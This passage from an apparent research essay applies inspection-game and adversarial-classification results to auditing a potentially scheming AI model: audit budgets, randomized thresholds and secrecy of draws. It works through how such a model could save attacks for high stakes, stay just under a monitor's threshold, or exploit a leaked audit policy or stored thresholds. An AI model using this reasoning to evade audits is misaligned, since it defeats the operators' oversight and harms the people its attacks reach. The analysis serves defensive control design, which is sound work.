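Let *p* be the chance that the inspector inspects in the first period. The inspector's average payoff is −*p* if the violator waits and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 if the violator acts. The inspector does best to make the two equal, because the violator would otherwise choose whichever is worse for the inspector. This gives *p* = 1/3 and an average payoff of −1/3. For the violator's chance of acting, *q*, the same reasoning gives 2*q* − 1 = −*q*, so *q* is also 1/3.

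With these probabilities, the inspector catches a violation one time in nine. A violation succeeds four times in nine, and no violation occurs in the other four. An inspector who always inspected in the same period would lose 1 every time, because the violator would act in the other period. Tossing a fair coin would reduce the average loss to 1/2. The inspector does best by saving the inspection for the second period twice as often as using it in the first, because an unused inspection deters a violation in the second period.

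#### More periods and more inspections

Dresher also found the value of the game for any number of periods *n* and inspections *m*, as long as there is only one intended violation. Writing C(*n*, *m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* periods out of *n*, the value to the inspector is

−C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)].

For two periods and one inspection, the formula gives −1/(1 + 2), or −1/3. The table shows the results for ten periods and the best probability of inspecting in the first period.

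| Inspections in ten periods | Chance of inspecting in the first period | Average payoff to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | −0.82 |
| 3 | 26% | −0.48 |
| 5 | 40% | −0.20 |
| 7 | 48% | −0.04 |

A single inspection offers little protection over ten periods, but seven offer almost complete protection. To keep some inspections for later, the inspector is less likely to inspect in the first period than the average rate would suggest. The difference is small with three inspections (26 percent instead of 30) but large with seven (48 percent instead of 70).

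For a threshold monitor, we can treat each alert as a period and each audit as an inspection. With 1,000 audits for 10,000 alerts, the formula gives a value of about −0.80, and the optimal probability of auditing the first alert is almost exactly 0.1. Auditing every alert with probability 0.1 gives the same result, since 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8. An operator who can audit only a tenth of the alerts therefore gains almost nothing by saving audits for later.

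The operator still has to avoid running out of audits. An operator who used a month's audits on the first 1,000 alerts would leave the remaining 9,000 unchecked, and a model that could tell would be able to attack without being audited. A deployed model may be unable to tell how many audits are left, but spreading them over the month has little downside.

#### When the attacker plans several violations

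Dresher's formula allows for only one violation, but a scheming model might plan many. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves a version with up to *k* violations, at most one per period. The violator keeps the reward from each successful violation, the rewards may differ, and the game ends when the violator is caught. Once the inspector has no inspections left, the violator acts in every remaining period until it has carried out all its intended violations.

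Von Stengel proved that the inspector's optimal probability of inspecting depends only on the periods left, the inspections left and the size of the penalty relative to the reward, so it doesn't change with the number of violations intended. For example, with three periods, one inspection, and a reward and penalty of 1, the inspector's optimal probability of inspecting in the first period is 1/4 whether the violator intends one violation or two. With one intended violation, the violator acts in the first period with probability 1/4 and the inspector's average loss is 1/2. With two, the violator's probability of acting in the first period rises to 5/12 and the inspector's average loss to 3/4.

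This matters because inspectors rarely learn what happened in a period they did not inspect. If the best strategy depended on how many violations had already succeeded, they could not follow it. Because it does not, they can act as if every violation were still to come, since their choice makes no difference if none remain. Auditors of an AI model are in the same position, because they do not know which unaudited actions were attacks. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, call this property of the solution very interesting, but nobody seems to have a simple explanation for it. Von Stengel looked for one and concluded that the algebraic proof was the best available.

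Von Stengel also showed that the inspector's strategy is independent of the number of violations only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake. That condition may not hold for an AI model, because withdrawing it from use is much the same penalty whether the attack was trivial or serious. This doesn't matter if all its attacks are worth about the same to it, but if some are worth far more than others, the best audit rate can depend on what it still plans to do.

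The +1 for a catch is another doubtful assumption, since most operators would prefer a model that never attacked to one they had caught, but it matters less. In a second version of the game, both sides lose when a violation is caught, though the inspector loses less than when one goes undetected. The inspector's equilibrium strategy stays the same because it depends on the violator's payoffs. It also stays the same if the inspector publicly commits to it, although the violator then complies as long as inspections remain.

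Ferguson and Melolidakis studied a version in which the game continues after a violator is caught. In their example, a company can either pay to dispose of each truckload of toxic waste legally or dump it in a river, and it pays a fine each time the inspector catches it dumping. In one case, the company can dump one load a day for 20 days, legal disposal of a load costs half as much as the fine, and the inspector can inspect only once. The inspector should then inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. In Dresher's game with 20 periods, the probability would be 1/21.

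The two answers differ because one inspection cannot deter the company. The company will dump nearly every day, so an inspection on almost any day will catch one load, and the inspector gains nothing by saving the inspection for later. In Dresher's game, by contrast, the inspection is valuable mainly as a threat. An operator should therefore decide what will happen when an audit catches an attack before deciding how to spread its audits.

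### Saving an attack for high stakes

In these games, the violator waits for an inspection to pass. It may also wait because a later attack would be worth more. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) analysed this choice for governments that hold a secret resource, such as a double agent or a code they have broken. Using the resource may reveal it, so a government must decide whether to risk it now or save it for a more important event.

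Axelrod illustrated the problem with a game in which a die roll sets the stakes and waiting costs money. A player who acts on any roll can expect to win $7 in total, one who waits for a three or higher can expect to win $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3 on average. He proved that the best policy in this type of model is always to act when the stakes reach a fixed minimum, although this need not hold in more general models.

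#### Stakes, stealth and persistence

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapts the model to secret ways of breaking into a rival's computers. It defines stealth, *S*, as the probability that such a resource still works in the next period if its owner uses it now, and persistence, *P*, as that probability if the owner leaves it alone. The owner knows the current stakes and how often higher or lower ones occur, but not when they will come.

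Suppose the owner acts whenever the stakes are at least *c*. Let *π* be the chance of this in any period and *G* the average stakes when it happens. If a payoff one period later is worth only a fraction *w* as much, the value *V* of the resource satisfies

*V* = *π*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *π*)*wPV*.

The first term covers periods in which the owner acts, collects *G* and may keep the resource. The second covers periods in which the owner waits. Solving for *V* gives

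*V* = *πG* / [1 − *wP* + *πw*(*P* − *S*)].

In one of the paper's examples, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, the discount factor *w* is 0.9, persistence *P* is 0.8 and stealth *S* is 0.4. If the owner acts only when the stakes are 3 or above, the chance of acting is *π* = 2/3 and the average gain from acting is *G* = 4.5, so the resource is worth 3/0.52, or 5.77. Always acting gives 5.47, and acting only at 6 gives 2.94. The best minimum stakes for acting rise with persistence, because an unused resource is more likely to remain available for higher stakes, and fall with stealth, because a used resource is more likely to be usable again.

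Patience adds only about 5 percent to the value in this example. It adds more when a few occasions matter much more than the rest. If the stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and everything else stays the same, the best policy is to act at 8 or above, which is worth 24 percent more than always acting. If the stakes never change, waiting has no benefit, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that the owner should use the resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Their example is criminals who exploit stolen credit card details.

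#### How a better monitor changes the timing

For a scheming model, the resource is its continued deployment. Persistence is the chance that the operator keeps using the model if it behaves. Stealth is the chance that the operator keeps using it after an attack, which also requires the attack to go uncaught. If persistence is 0.8 per period and an attack is caught with probability *d*, stealth is 0.8 × (1 − *d*).

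In the earlier example with uneven stakes from 1 to 32, if the catch probability is 8 percent, the model's best policy is to attack whenever the stakes are at least 2, which is five periods in six. If the catch probability is 80 percent, it should wait for stakes of at least 16, which occur in one period in three. The average stakes of an attack then roughly double, from 12.4 to 24, which an operator who only counted attempts would miss. The better monitor is still a large improvement, because if a catch also prevents the harm, the total value the model can expect falls from 29 to 3.4.

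Axelrod and Iliev also argue that defenders would be wrong to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate. A coding agent's clean record on routine bug fixes is weak evidence about how it would act with access to the company's payment system. Axelrod had earlier warned that leaders may be most overconfident about what an opponent will do when the stakes become large. Testers can stage a high-stakes situation before deployment, but a model that recognises the test may hold back.

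#### How well the model fits real decisions

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Stuxnet relied on four undisclosed software flaws, and they infer that its persistence was low because the discovery of a flaw could have spoiled the attack. Its designers had also taken great care to make it stealthy. Low persistence and high stealth both favour early use, and the attackers seem to have used it promptly.

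China's halt of rare-earth exports in 2010 fits less well. China supplied 97 percent of the world's exports of these materials, which electronics makers need, and could probably have kept that position for years. It cut off supplies during a dispute over a fishing captain Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources, so China could not use the threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for higher stakes.

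These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because the researchers estimated stealth and persistence after the events and treat the case that does not fit as a mistake by the government. That case suggests that real decision-makers can be less patient than the theory recommends, and the same may be true of an AI model.

A deployed model also has less reason to wait than an attacker who knows of a secret software flaw. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that others independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two popular browsers over three years, so an unused flaw could last a long time. AI companies replace their models much faster, as OpenAI did with several GPT-5 releases within eight months. A model that expected its operator to retire it soon would do better to attack at lower stakes, unless it expected its successor to pursue the same aim.

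Operators can reduce a model's incentive to wait by limiting how much harm it can do on any single occasion. Axelrod points out that treaty drafters can sometimes divide implementation into stages with similar stakes, so that neither side ever has a strong reason to break the treaty by surprise. Staged troop withdrawals work this way. An operator could similarly give an agent narrow, temporary permissions instead of lasting access to everything. If no occasion is worth much more than the others, the model gains little by waiting for higher stakes, though it can still wait for an occasion when its attack would score below the threshold.

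## What randomizing the threshold gains and costs

A model that waits until its attack would score just below the threshold relies on the threshold staying fixed. If the operator draws a new threshold at random for each action, the model can be certain that a harmful attack will escape an audit only if it scores below the lowest possible threshold. But the extra audits of moderately suspicious actions use the same budget, so the auditors will sometimes skip a highly suspicious one.

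### From a random threshold to an audit probability

Suppose the operator tosses a coin for each action and sets the threshold at 0.7 on heads and 0.9 on tails. The auditors then examine every action that scores 0.95, about half of those that score 0.8, and none that score 0.6. In general, the probability of auditing an action with score *s*, written *a*(*s*), is the probability that the threshold is *s* or lower. *a*(*s*) can't fall as *s* rises, because a threshold that flags one action also flags every action with a higher score.

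The operator can also choose the audit probabilities first. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) gives a method for this. For each action, the operator draws a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and audits the action if *a*(*s*) is at least that number. An action with *a*(*s*) = 0.3 then has a 30 percent chance of an audit. A randomized threshold and a rising audit probability are therefore the same policy, and the second form is easier to calculate with.

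Drawing a separate threshold for each action also keeps the auditors' workload steady. At an average audit rate of 1 percent, 10,000 actions lead to about 100 audits, usually within 10 either way. With a single draw for the whole day, the auditors would have far too much to read on some days and nothing on others.

### The policy that limits the worst attack

Let *B*(*s*) be the most harm that an unaudited attack with score *s* can do, and suppose an audit always comes in time to prevent the harm. An attack at that score then does an average harm of

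(1 − *a*(*s*)) × *B*(*s*).

A model that knows the policy but cannot learn the drawn threshold before it acts does best by attacking at the score where this product is largest. The operator wants to make that maximum as small as possible.

To hold the average harm to some limit *v* at every score, the operator needs (1 − *a*(*s*)) × *B*(*s*) ≤ *v*, which rearranges to *a*(*s*) ≥ 1 − *v*/*B*(*s*). Where *B*(*s*) is no more than *v*, even an unaudited attack stays within the limit, so no audits are necessary. The cheapest policy that meets the limit is therefore

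*a*(*s*) = max(0, 1 − *v*/*B*(*s*)).

The audit budget determines *v*. If *f*(*s*) is the share of honest actions with score *s*, and attacks are too rare to affect the workload, the share of all actions that the policy audits is the sum of *f*(*s*) × *a*(*s*) over all scores. This share grows as *v* falls, so the operator lowers *v* until the audits use up the whole budget. No other policy within the budget has a better worst case, because a lower *v* would require more audits at every score the policy already covers and so exceed the budget.

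Under this policy, an attack's expected value to the model is exactly *v* at any score the auditors sometimes check and at most *v* at any other score, so the model gains nothing by choosing its score carefully.

#### An example with four bands

Suppose the monitor sorts actions into four bands of rising suspicion, A to D, and the auditors can examine 1 percent of all actions. With a fixed threshold at the bottom of band C, they examine every action in bands C and D, which uses the full 1 percent.

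| Band | Share of honest actions | Harm of an unaudited attack | Audited under the fixed threshold | Audited under the randomized threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.5% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 1.5% | 2 | 0% | 19.8% |
| C | 0.9% | 5 | 100% | 67.9% |
| D | 0.1% | 20 | 100% | 92.0% |
| Worst-case average harm | | | 2 | 1.60 |

Against the fixed threshold, the model attacks in band B and does a harm of 2 every time. To find the randomized policy, assume that *v* lies between 1 and 2, so that only bands B, C and D need audits. The budget then requires

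0.015(1 − *v*/2) + 0.009(1 − *v*/5) + 0.001(1 − *v*/20) = 0.01.

The left side simplifies to 0.025 − 0.00935*v*, which gives *v* = 1.60 and the audit probabilities in the last column. To produce these probabilities, the operator sets the threshold at the bottom of band B for 19.8 percent of actions, at the bottom of C for 48.1 percent and at the bottom of D for 24.1 percent. For the remaining 8 percent, the operator sets it too high for any action to reach.

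Randomizing the threshold helps because it frees audits that a fixed threshold wastes. The fixed threshold holds the harm from attacks in bands C and D to zero, although the model can always cause a harm of 2 in band B. Auditing 60 percent of band C and 90 percent of band D would be enough to hold the harm there to 2 as well, and would use audits on only 0.63 percent of all actions. The operator can use the other 0.37 percent to lower the worst case in all three bands together. Each reduction of 0.1 requires auditing about 0.09 percent more of all actions, so the freed audits lower the worst case by about 0.4.

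Suppose instead that band B holds 9 percent of honest actions and band A 90 percent. The operator can free the same 0.37 percent from C and D, but lowering the worst case by 0.1 takes 0.47 percent, because band B holds six times as many honest actions. The worst case then falls only to 1.92, and the auditors check 4 percent of band B. How much randomizing helps thus depends largely on how many honest actions score just below the old threshold, which an operator can count in its own logs.

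A larger audit budget also helps much less past a certain point. With the original shares, an operator who randomizes can reduce the worst case to 1 by auditing 1.57 percent of actions, while one who uses a fixed threshold would have to audit 2.5 percent. Reducing the worst case further requires auditing band A, which holds nearly all the honest work, so reaching 0.5 would mean auditing about half of all actions.

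### How a penalty changes the numbers

So far, a model that gets caught has lost nothing except the attack itself. Suppose it also loses *P*, and that it values a successful attack at the harm done. An attack is then worth

(1 − *a*)*B* − *aP* = *B* − *a*(*B* + *P*)

to the model. This is zero or less, and the model has no reason to attack, if

*a* ≥ *B*/(*B* + *P*).

In the small game at the start, *B* was 1 and *P* was 4, so the break-even audit rate was one in five. To hold the model's payoff to *u*, the operator sets *a* = (*B* − *u*)/(*B* + *P*). This formula gives the earlier rule, *a* = 1 − *u*/*B*, when there is no penalty, and the condition for deterrence, *a* = *B*/(*B* + *P*), when *u* is zero.

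In the four-band example with a penalty of 50, the auditors can deter attacks outside band A by checking 3.8 percent of band B, 9.1 percent of band C and 28.6 percent of band D. These checks cover only 0.17 percent of all actions, or 0.46 percent if band B holds 9 percent of honest actions. Both totals are less than half the budget. An audit rate of 2 percent would deter attacks in band A, but the band is so large that the auditors would have to check 1.9 percent of all actions. That exceeds the budget, so attacks that do a harm of 1 remain worthwhile for the model.

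With a fixed threshold, no penalty would protect band B, because the model is never caught there. Even a small chance of an audit gives the penalty some deterrent effect, but the penalty can't be too small. At *P* = 5, deterring attacks in bands B to D requires auditing 0.96 percent of all actions, nearly the whole budget.

Cutting audits to the level that deterrence seems to require is risky, because it is unclear what, if anything, counts as a penalty for a model. If the operator assumed a penalty of 50 and audited only 28.6 percent of band D, a model that did not care about being caught could attack there and cause an average harm of 14.3. The policy that ignores penalties limits the average harm from the same attack to 1.60.

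### Why the defender randomizes, and over which thresholds

In the policies above, the operator moves first and the model responds. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) shows that randomizing is also necessary when neither side commits. Instead of an audit budget, the defender in that paper faces a penalty for each false alarm. As in the small game with a single action, usually no pair of fixed choices is stable.

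The defender in their model can flag any set of behaviours she likes, so 20 possible behaviours allow more than a million rules. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that she loses nothing by considering only 21 of these, each of which flags every behaviour whose reward to the attacker reaches some threshold. This works because both sides' payoffs depend only on how likely each behaviour is to be flagged, and in equilibrium a more rewarding behaviour is at least as likely to be flagged as a less rewarding one. Choosing the threshold at random can produce any set of probabilities that follows this pattern.

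The analysis also gives the probability of using each threshold. In its model, the attacker keeps the reward even when caught, but then incurs a fixed penalty *c*. The attacker is indifferent between two neighbouring rewards if the chance of detection rises by the difference between them divided by *c*, so the threshold that separates them is drawn with that probability. In one example, an attacker can hit a server up to 100 times, each hit is worth 1, and the penalty for detection is 120. Most of the thresholds in use then have a probability of 1/120. A 61st hit therefore adds 1 to both the reward and the expected penalty (120 × 1/120).

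The range of thresholds extends to the highest reward, so the defender sometimes uses a rule that flags almost nobody. Dritsoula and colleagues call this somewhat counterintuitive. The four-band policy similarly audits nothing in 8 percent of its draws.

The attacker randomizes too. Over most of the range of rewards he uses, he chooses each behaviour in proportion to how often honest users show it. Attacks then make up the same share of the traffic at each of these rewards, so the defender has no reason to concentrate on any one of them.

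The audit probability in this model rises in a straight line with the reward because detection comes too late to take the reward away, whereas the rule 1 − *v*/*B* levels off as the harm grows. The assumption of late detection suits a coding agent that has already copied customer records by the time anyone reads the alert, so an audit can only deter or prevent the next attack. It suits a bank less well if the bank can still stop the payment. Roussillon and Loiseau consider the assumption unreasonable for bank fraud, and they let the attacker's gain when undetected and loss when detected both vary freely between attacks. They also allow for several types of attacker, where the defender knows only how likely each type is. The best defence in their model is still a random threshold, applied to a score that reflects what attackers stand to gain.

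The most useful part of this work for an operator may be the advice on what to score. The threshold should apply to how much an attacker could gain, but many monitors score how much an action looks like a past attack. Randomizing does little about harmful actions that look routine, because they score low and a random threshold will rarely or never be low enough to flag them. The formula for *a*(*s*) accounts for such actions in principle, because *B*(*s*) is the most harm possible at a given score. But if a low-scoring band contains even one very harmful kind of attack, the formula requires frequent audits of the whole band, which takes much more effort than improving the score first.

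### Savings calculated for a real intrusion detector

An operator also faces attackers who ignore the monitor. In the earlier example from Lisý and colleagues, which includes such attackers, the best fixed policy was to flag everything, at a loss of 1. A random threshold can reduce the average loss to about 0.78. The attacker's reward in that example rises from 1 to 2 as the threshold goes from 0 to 1, and the penalty is 1. By the deterrence formula, the defender has to catch the weakest attacks with probability 1/2 and those at 0.5 with probability 3/5. If she sets the threshold at 0 half the time and at 0.5 two fifths of the time, and spreads the remaining tenth in between, rational attackers have nothing to gain.

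Lisý and colleagues used this example to prove that the exact optimum can require infinitely many thresholds. This is not a problem in practice, because they also proved that a limited set of thresholds comes close. If no cost changes by more than Δ between neighbouring thresholds in the set, a defender who uses only that set does at most 2Δ worse than the optimum.

They then calculated the best policies for ROC curves measured on a real network intrusion detector. They compared these against a demanding baseline, a fixed threshold that already allowed for rational attackers. Over 34 curves, committing to a random threshold reduced the defender's expected loss by 5 to 20 percent, with an average of 15 percent. Without commitment, the average reduction was 9 percent. Most of the reduction came from attackers attacking less intensely. In one case, they attacked at less than half the intensity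 they would have used against the fixed threshold. Randomizing between just two thresholds was enough to reduce the expected loss substantially.

The curves are real, but Lisý and colleagues calculated how a rational attacker would respond instead of observing real attackers. They assumed equal numbers of rational and careless attackers, a loss of 15 for each false alarm, and a penalty of 2 for being caught, compared with a reward of up to 10.

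The lack of an audit budget is a bigger problem for applying the percentages to AI agents. The model penalizes the defender for false alarms but doesn't limit their number. In one solution, she spends 13.5 percent of the time at a threshold that flags nearly 80 percent of harmless events. Even used that rarely, this threshold would flag more than 10 percent of all harmless events, ten times what the auditors in the four-band example can examine. The study is therefore good evidence that randomizing can help with realistic ROC curves, but it provides little evidence of how much it would help an operator with few auditors.

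### Randomizing the order of audits in a hospital

Hospital privacy officers have a strict audit budget. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) looked for the best way to choose which alerts to investigate in *Get Your Workload in Order*. The alerts are sorted by type instead of scored. One type, for example, is an employee opening a neighbour's record, and others cover the records of colleagues or people with the same surname.

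Under the policy, auditors draw an order of alert types at random and work through it until the budget runs out, with a maximum number of audits for each type. Employees know the policy but not the order drawn, and they decide whether to open a record and whose. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so the researchers used a search that lowers the maximums step by step. On a small artificial problem, the search came within 1 percent of the best possible result after checking only about 2.5 percent of the combinations. Four alert types have 24 possible orders, but the best policy for each budget drew from only four of them.

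They tested the method on 28 working days of hospital records, with seven types of alert averaging about 420 alerts a day in total. They simulated the employees who might misuse records and invented their payoffs. The policy beat three simpler ones. The most natural of the three starts with the alerts where a violation would be worth most to the employee. It did very badly because its order is predictable, so an employee can choose a violation that the auditors are unlikely to reach. Starting with the most valuable violations also did poorly on a second dataset, of 1,000 credit card applications.

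The random order deterred every simulated employee at a budget of 90 audits a day, which is fewer than the deterrence formula suggests are needed. An employee gained 10 to 27 from a successful violation, lost 15 if caught, and lost 1 for each attempt. With those payoffs, deterrence should require auditing 36 to 62 percent of alerts, depending on the type, but 90 audits cover only about 21 percent of the alerts on an average day. The difference arises partly because a fixed number of audits covers a larger share of the alerts on quiet days. Another possible reason is that the test used only 50 employees and 50 patients, so some types of alert may hardly have occurred. The result is therefore better evidence that a random order beats a predictable one than that any particular budget is enough.

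Yan and colleagues point out other limitations. They assume that the auditor knows who the potential violators are, that everyone is fully rational, and that each violation is over in an instant. They also did not test how sensitive the results are to the payoffs they chose.

### The cost of skipping suspicious actions

In the four-band example, the randomized policy skips 8 percent of the actions in band D, the most suspicious band. Out of 10 million actions in total, auditors would leave about 800 band D actions unread. If one of those turned out to be an attack, the operator would have to explain that the monitor gave it the highest rating and that nobody read it because a random draw left it out.

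The operator can fix this problem by auditing all of band D, which is so small that this means auditing only another 0.008 percent of actions. If the operator takes these audits from bands B and C, the worst case rises from 1.60 to 1.61. Skipping audits matters more in band C, where nearly a third of attacks escape, but auditing all of band C as well would bring back the fixed threshold.

#### Attackers who do not respond

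Random skipping helps only against an attacker that adjusts to it. A careless attacker that always lands in band C would do no harm under the fixed threshold but an average of 1.60 under the randomized one. If careless attacks like these make up more than about 20 percent of the total, and the rest come from a model that responds to the policy, the fixed threshold allows less harm on average. That figure drops to about 4 percent when band B holds 9 percent of honest actions. The misbehaviour that AI companies have reported so far looks more like carelessness or overreach than calculation, so an operator can't dismiss the added harm from careless attackers.

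Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, reached a similar conclusion about randomizing between two detectors. The defender should usually use the more accurate detector against indiscriminate attacks, such as mass-mailed spam, but should choose between the two with equal probability against targeted attacks, even if one is better.

However, the coin often helps little. Suppose the two detectors disagree on a share Δ of cases. An attack designed to get past one of them always succeeds if the defender uses that one, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if she uses the other. With a fair coin, its overall chance of success is 1 − Δ/2. Two accurate detectors can't disagree often. If each is wrong in 2 percent of cases, they disagree in at most 4 percent, and the attack succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. The defender therefore does worse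 against a targeted attack when her detectors are more accurate, a conclusion that Vorobeychik and Li call remarkable. They take it as a sign that a model with only targeted attacks is too narrow, and don't recommend using bad detectors.

An operator should therefore not expect much from switching at random between two AI monitors built on similar models. Two thresholds on the same score are more useful, because an attack that scores just below the higher threshold will still be above the lower one. A 2015 follow-up by Li and Vorobeychik, *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, separates the learning step from the operational decision about what to do with each case, and randomizes the decision. An operator can likewise randomize the audit decision and leave the monitor unchanged.

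#### Wrong estimates and imperfect audits

The randomized policy also relies more heavily on estimates of harm. Suppose an attack in band C can do a harm of 10, twice the operator's estimate. The fixed threshold still catches every attack there, so its worst case remains 2, but the randomized policy's worst case doubles to 3.2. Underestimating harm in band B is worse for the fixed threshold. If attacks there can do 4 instead of 2, the fixed threshold allows the full 4 and the randomized policy allows 3.2. Operators should therefore be more reluctant to skip actions in a band whose maximum harm is hard to estimate.

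Auditors' mistakes can eliminate the reduction in worst-case harm that randomizing provides. If auditors fail to recognise one attack in ten, an attack in band D does an average harm of 2 even when they examine every action in the band. The fixed threshold already limits the worst case to 2, and no policy can then lower it further. The randomized policy would allow a worst case of 3.4 if the operator didn't adjust it. By recalculating it, the operator could match the fixed threshold while auditing 0.7 percent of actions instead of 1 percent.

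#### One attack or many

The rule 1 − *v*/*B* limits the harm of a single attack. A model that keeps attacking until it is caught succeeds (1 − *a*)/*a* times on average, so its total harm in a band is *B*(1 − *a*)/*a*. Under the randomized policy, that comes to 1.7 in band D but 8.1 in band B, where the attacks are smaller and the auditors look less often. To hold the total to the same value *H* in every band, the operator should set

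*a* = *B*/(*B* + *H*).

This is the deterrence formula with *H* in place of the penalty. With a budget of 1 percent, *H* comes to about 4.6.

| Policy | Audited in bands B, C and D | Worst single attack | Highest total before the first catch in bands B to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0%, 100%, 100% | 2 | No limit |
| Randomized to limit one attack | 20%, 68%, 92% | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| Randomized to limit the total | 30%, 52%, 81% | 3.8 | 4.6 |

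The last policy nearly halves the total harm that a persistent attacker can do, but a single attack in band D now does an average harm of 3.8, more than under the fixed threshold. An operator who mainly fears a slow leak of customer records might accept that, but one who fears a single disastrous action would not. None of the three policies audits anything in band A, so a model can keep doing a harm of 1 per attack there for as long as it is deployed.

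## What the attacker should be assumed to know

The worst-case figures for the randomized threshold apply to an attacker that knows how likely an audit is at each score and can predict its own action's score, but can't predict which threshold the operator will draw. A real model may know more or less than this, which can change which policy is better.

### Four pieces of knowledge and their price

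A model may know only that a monitor exists, or it may also know the audit policy, which gives the chance of an audit at each score. The policy is of limited use unless the model can also predict the score of its own action, which depends on how the monitor judges that particular command. If the operator randomizes audits, the model may also know the random draw, and therefore whether auditors will examine an action with that score.

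The four-band example shows how much this knowledge helps the attacker. There, an unaudited attack causes harm of 1 in band A, 2 in B, 5 in C and 20 in D, and a caught model loses only the attack. The fixed threshold sends everything in bands C and D to the auditors, while the randomized one spreads the same number of audits over B, C and D.

If a model knows nothing about the policy and always attempts the greatest harm, all its attacks land in band D. The auditors catch every one under the fixed threshold, so the harm is 0. Under the randomized threshold, they skip 8.0 percent of band D, and the average harm is 0.080 × 20, or 1.60.

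A model that knows the policy and can predict its score causes a harm of 2 under the fixed threshold by attacking in band B. Under the randomized threshold, it causes an average harm of 1.60, no more than the ignorant model does.

A model that also sees the draw can pick the most harmful band below the threshold. That is band A when the threshold is at the bottom of B, band B when it is at the bottom of C, band C when it is at the bottom of D, and band D when it is out of reach. Weighted by the probability of each draw, the average harm is

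0.198 × 1 + 0.481 × 2 + 0.241 × 5 + 0.080 × 20 ≈ 3.97.

Under the fixed threshold there is no draw to see, so the harm stays at 2.

In 8 percent of draws nobody audits anything, and these draws contribute 1.60 of that 3.97. Always auditing band D eliminates such draws, and the last column of the table shows the result.

| What the model knows | Fixed threshold | Randomized threshold | Randomized, but auditing all of band D |
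|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the policy; always attempts the greatest harm | 0 | 1.60 | 0 |
| The policy, but its action scores one band too high 30% of the time | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| The policy and its own score | 2 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| The policy, its own score and the draw | 2 | 3.97 | 2.77 |

The second row shows that the average harm depends on how well the model predicts its score. Against the fixed threshold, the model aims for band B, but 30 percent of its attacks land in band C, where the auditors catch them, so the average harm is 0.7 × 2 = 1.40. Against the randomized threshold, it can aim for band D, the highest band, so it cannot overshoot and still averages 1.60. The fixed threshold therefore allows less harm if the model misjudges its score more than about 20 percent of the time.

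Randomizing the threshold protects against a leaked policy. In its plain form, it reduces the average harm by 0.40 if the model knows the policy, but adds 1.60 if the model doesn't know it and aims for band D. An operator would have to be at least 80 percent sure that the model knows the policy before plain randomization gave the lower average harm. If the operator also audits all of band D, randomizing adds almost no harm from that kind of ignorant attacker. The extra auditing doesn't help against an ignorant attacker whose attacks happen to land in band C, where the average harm is still 1.61, compared with 0 under the fixed threshold.

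These figures cover a single attack. Leaking a fixed threshold is more damaging if the model attacks repeatedly, because nothing then limits the total harm the model can do in band B.

### Keeping the draw secret

The randomized policy loses its advantage even if the model sees the draw only some of the time. If the model sees it on one occasion in six, the average harm rises to 2, the same as under the fixed threshold. If band D is always audited, the average harm reaches 2 when the model sees the draw on one occasion in three.

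If the draw always leaks, the operator should stop randomizing. Lowering a visible threshold from the bottom of band C to the bottom of B reduces harm by 1 each time but uses extra audits. To offset these, the operator has to raise the threshold to the bottom of D five times for every three reductions, and each increase adds 3 to the harm.

To be safest, the operator should draw the threshold only after the model has issued its command and the score has been recorded, so that the threshold doesn't exist yet when the model chooses its action. If the audit is supposed to prevent the harm, the draw also has to come before the command takes effect. An operator who draws thresholds in advance has to store them, and a coding agent with wide access to files might find them. A poor random number generator creates a similar risk, because the model may be able to predict its next output from earlier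 ones.

Drawing a separate threshold for each action also limits what a model can learn from past audits. If one threshold applied all day, a model that learned in the morning that auditors had read an action scoring 0.75 would know the afternoon's threshold was at most 0.75. With separate draws, the model could learn only about the policy, which the operator already assumes it knows, so the discovery wouldn't help it predict the next threshold.

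#### When one part of the draw leaks

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, studied attackers who see only part of the defender's random assignment of guards, for example by checking whether one building has a guard before they strike. In their example, a defender has two guards for four targets. If target 1 or 2 is attacked, she gains 1 if a guard is there and loses 2 if not. For targets 3 and 4, she gains 2 or loses 1. If she guards each of the first two targets two thirds of the time and each of the others one third of the time, she breaks even on average whichever target is attacked.

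Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. If the defender always sends her two guards either to targets 1 and 2 or to targets 3 and 4, the attacker can work out where both are, and the defender loses 4/3 on average. If she guards each target with the same probability as before but varies which targets she guards together, her average loss falls to 8/9. Her best strategy is to always guard target 1, so that looking at it reveals nothing, and vary only the other guard's position, which lowers her loss to 1/3.

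The harm a leak would cause therefore depends on how the draws for different scores are related, as well as on the chance of an audit at each score. If the operator replaced the single threshold with a separate coin toss for each band, keeping the same audit probabilities, a model that saw all the tosses would do an average harm of 4.21 instead of 3.97. A threshold low enough to cover band B also covers C and D, whereas a guard at one target can't protect another.

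Xu and colleagues proved that a key step in their method for computing the best strategy under leakage is NP-hard even in very simple security games. They also found an efficient method for cases where only a few targets can leak. To use that method, an operator would first have to list which parts of the audit process an agent can observe.

### The case for assuming a known policy

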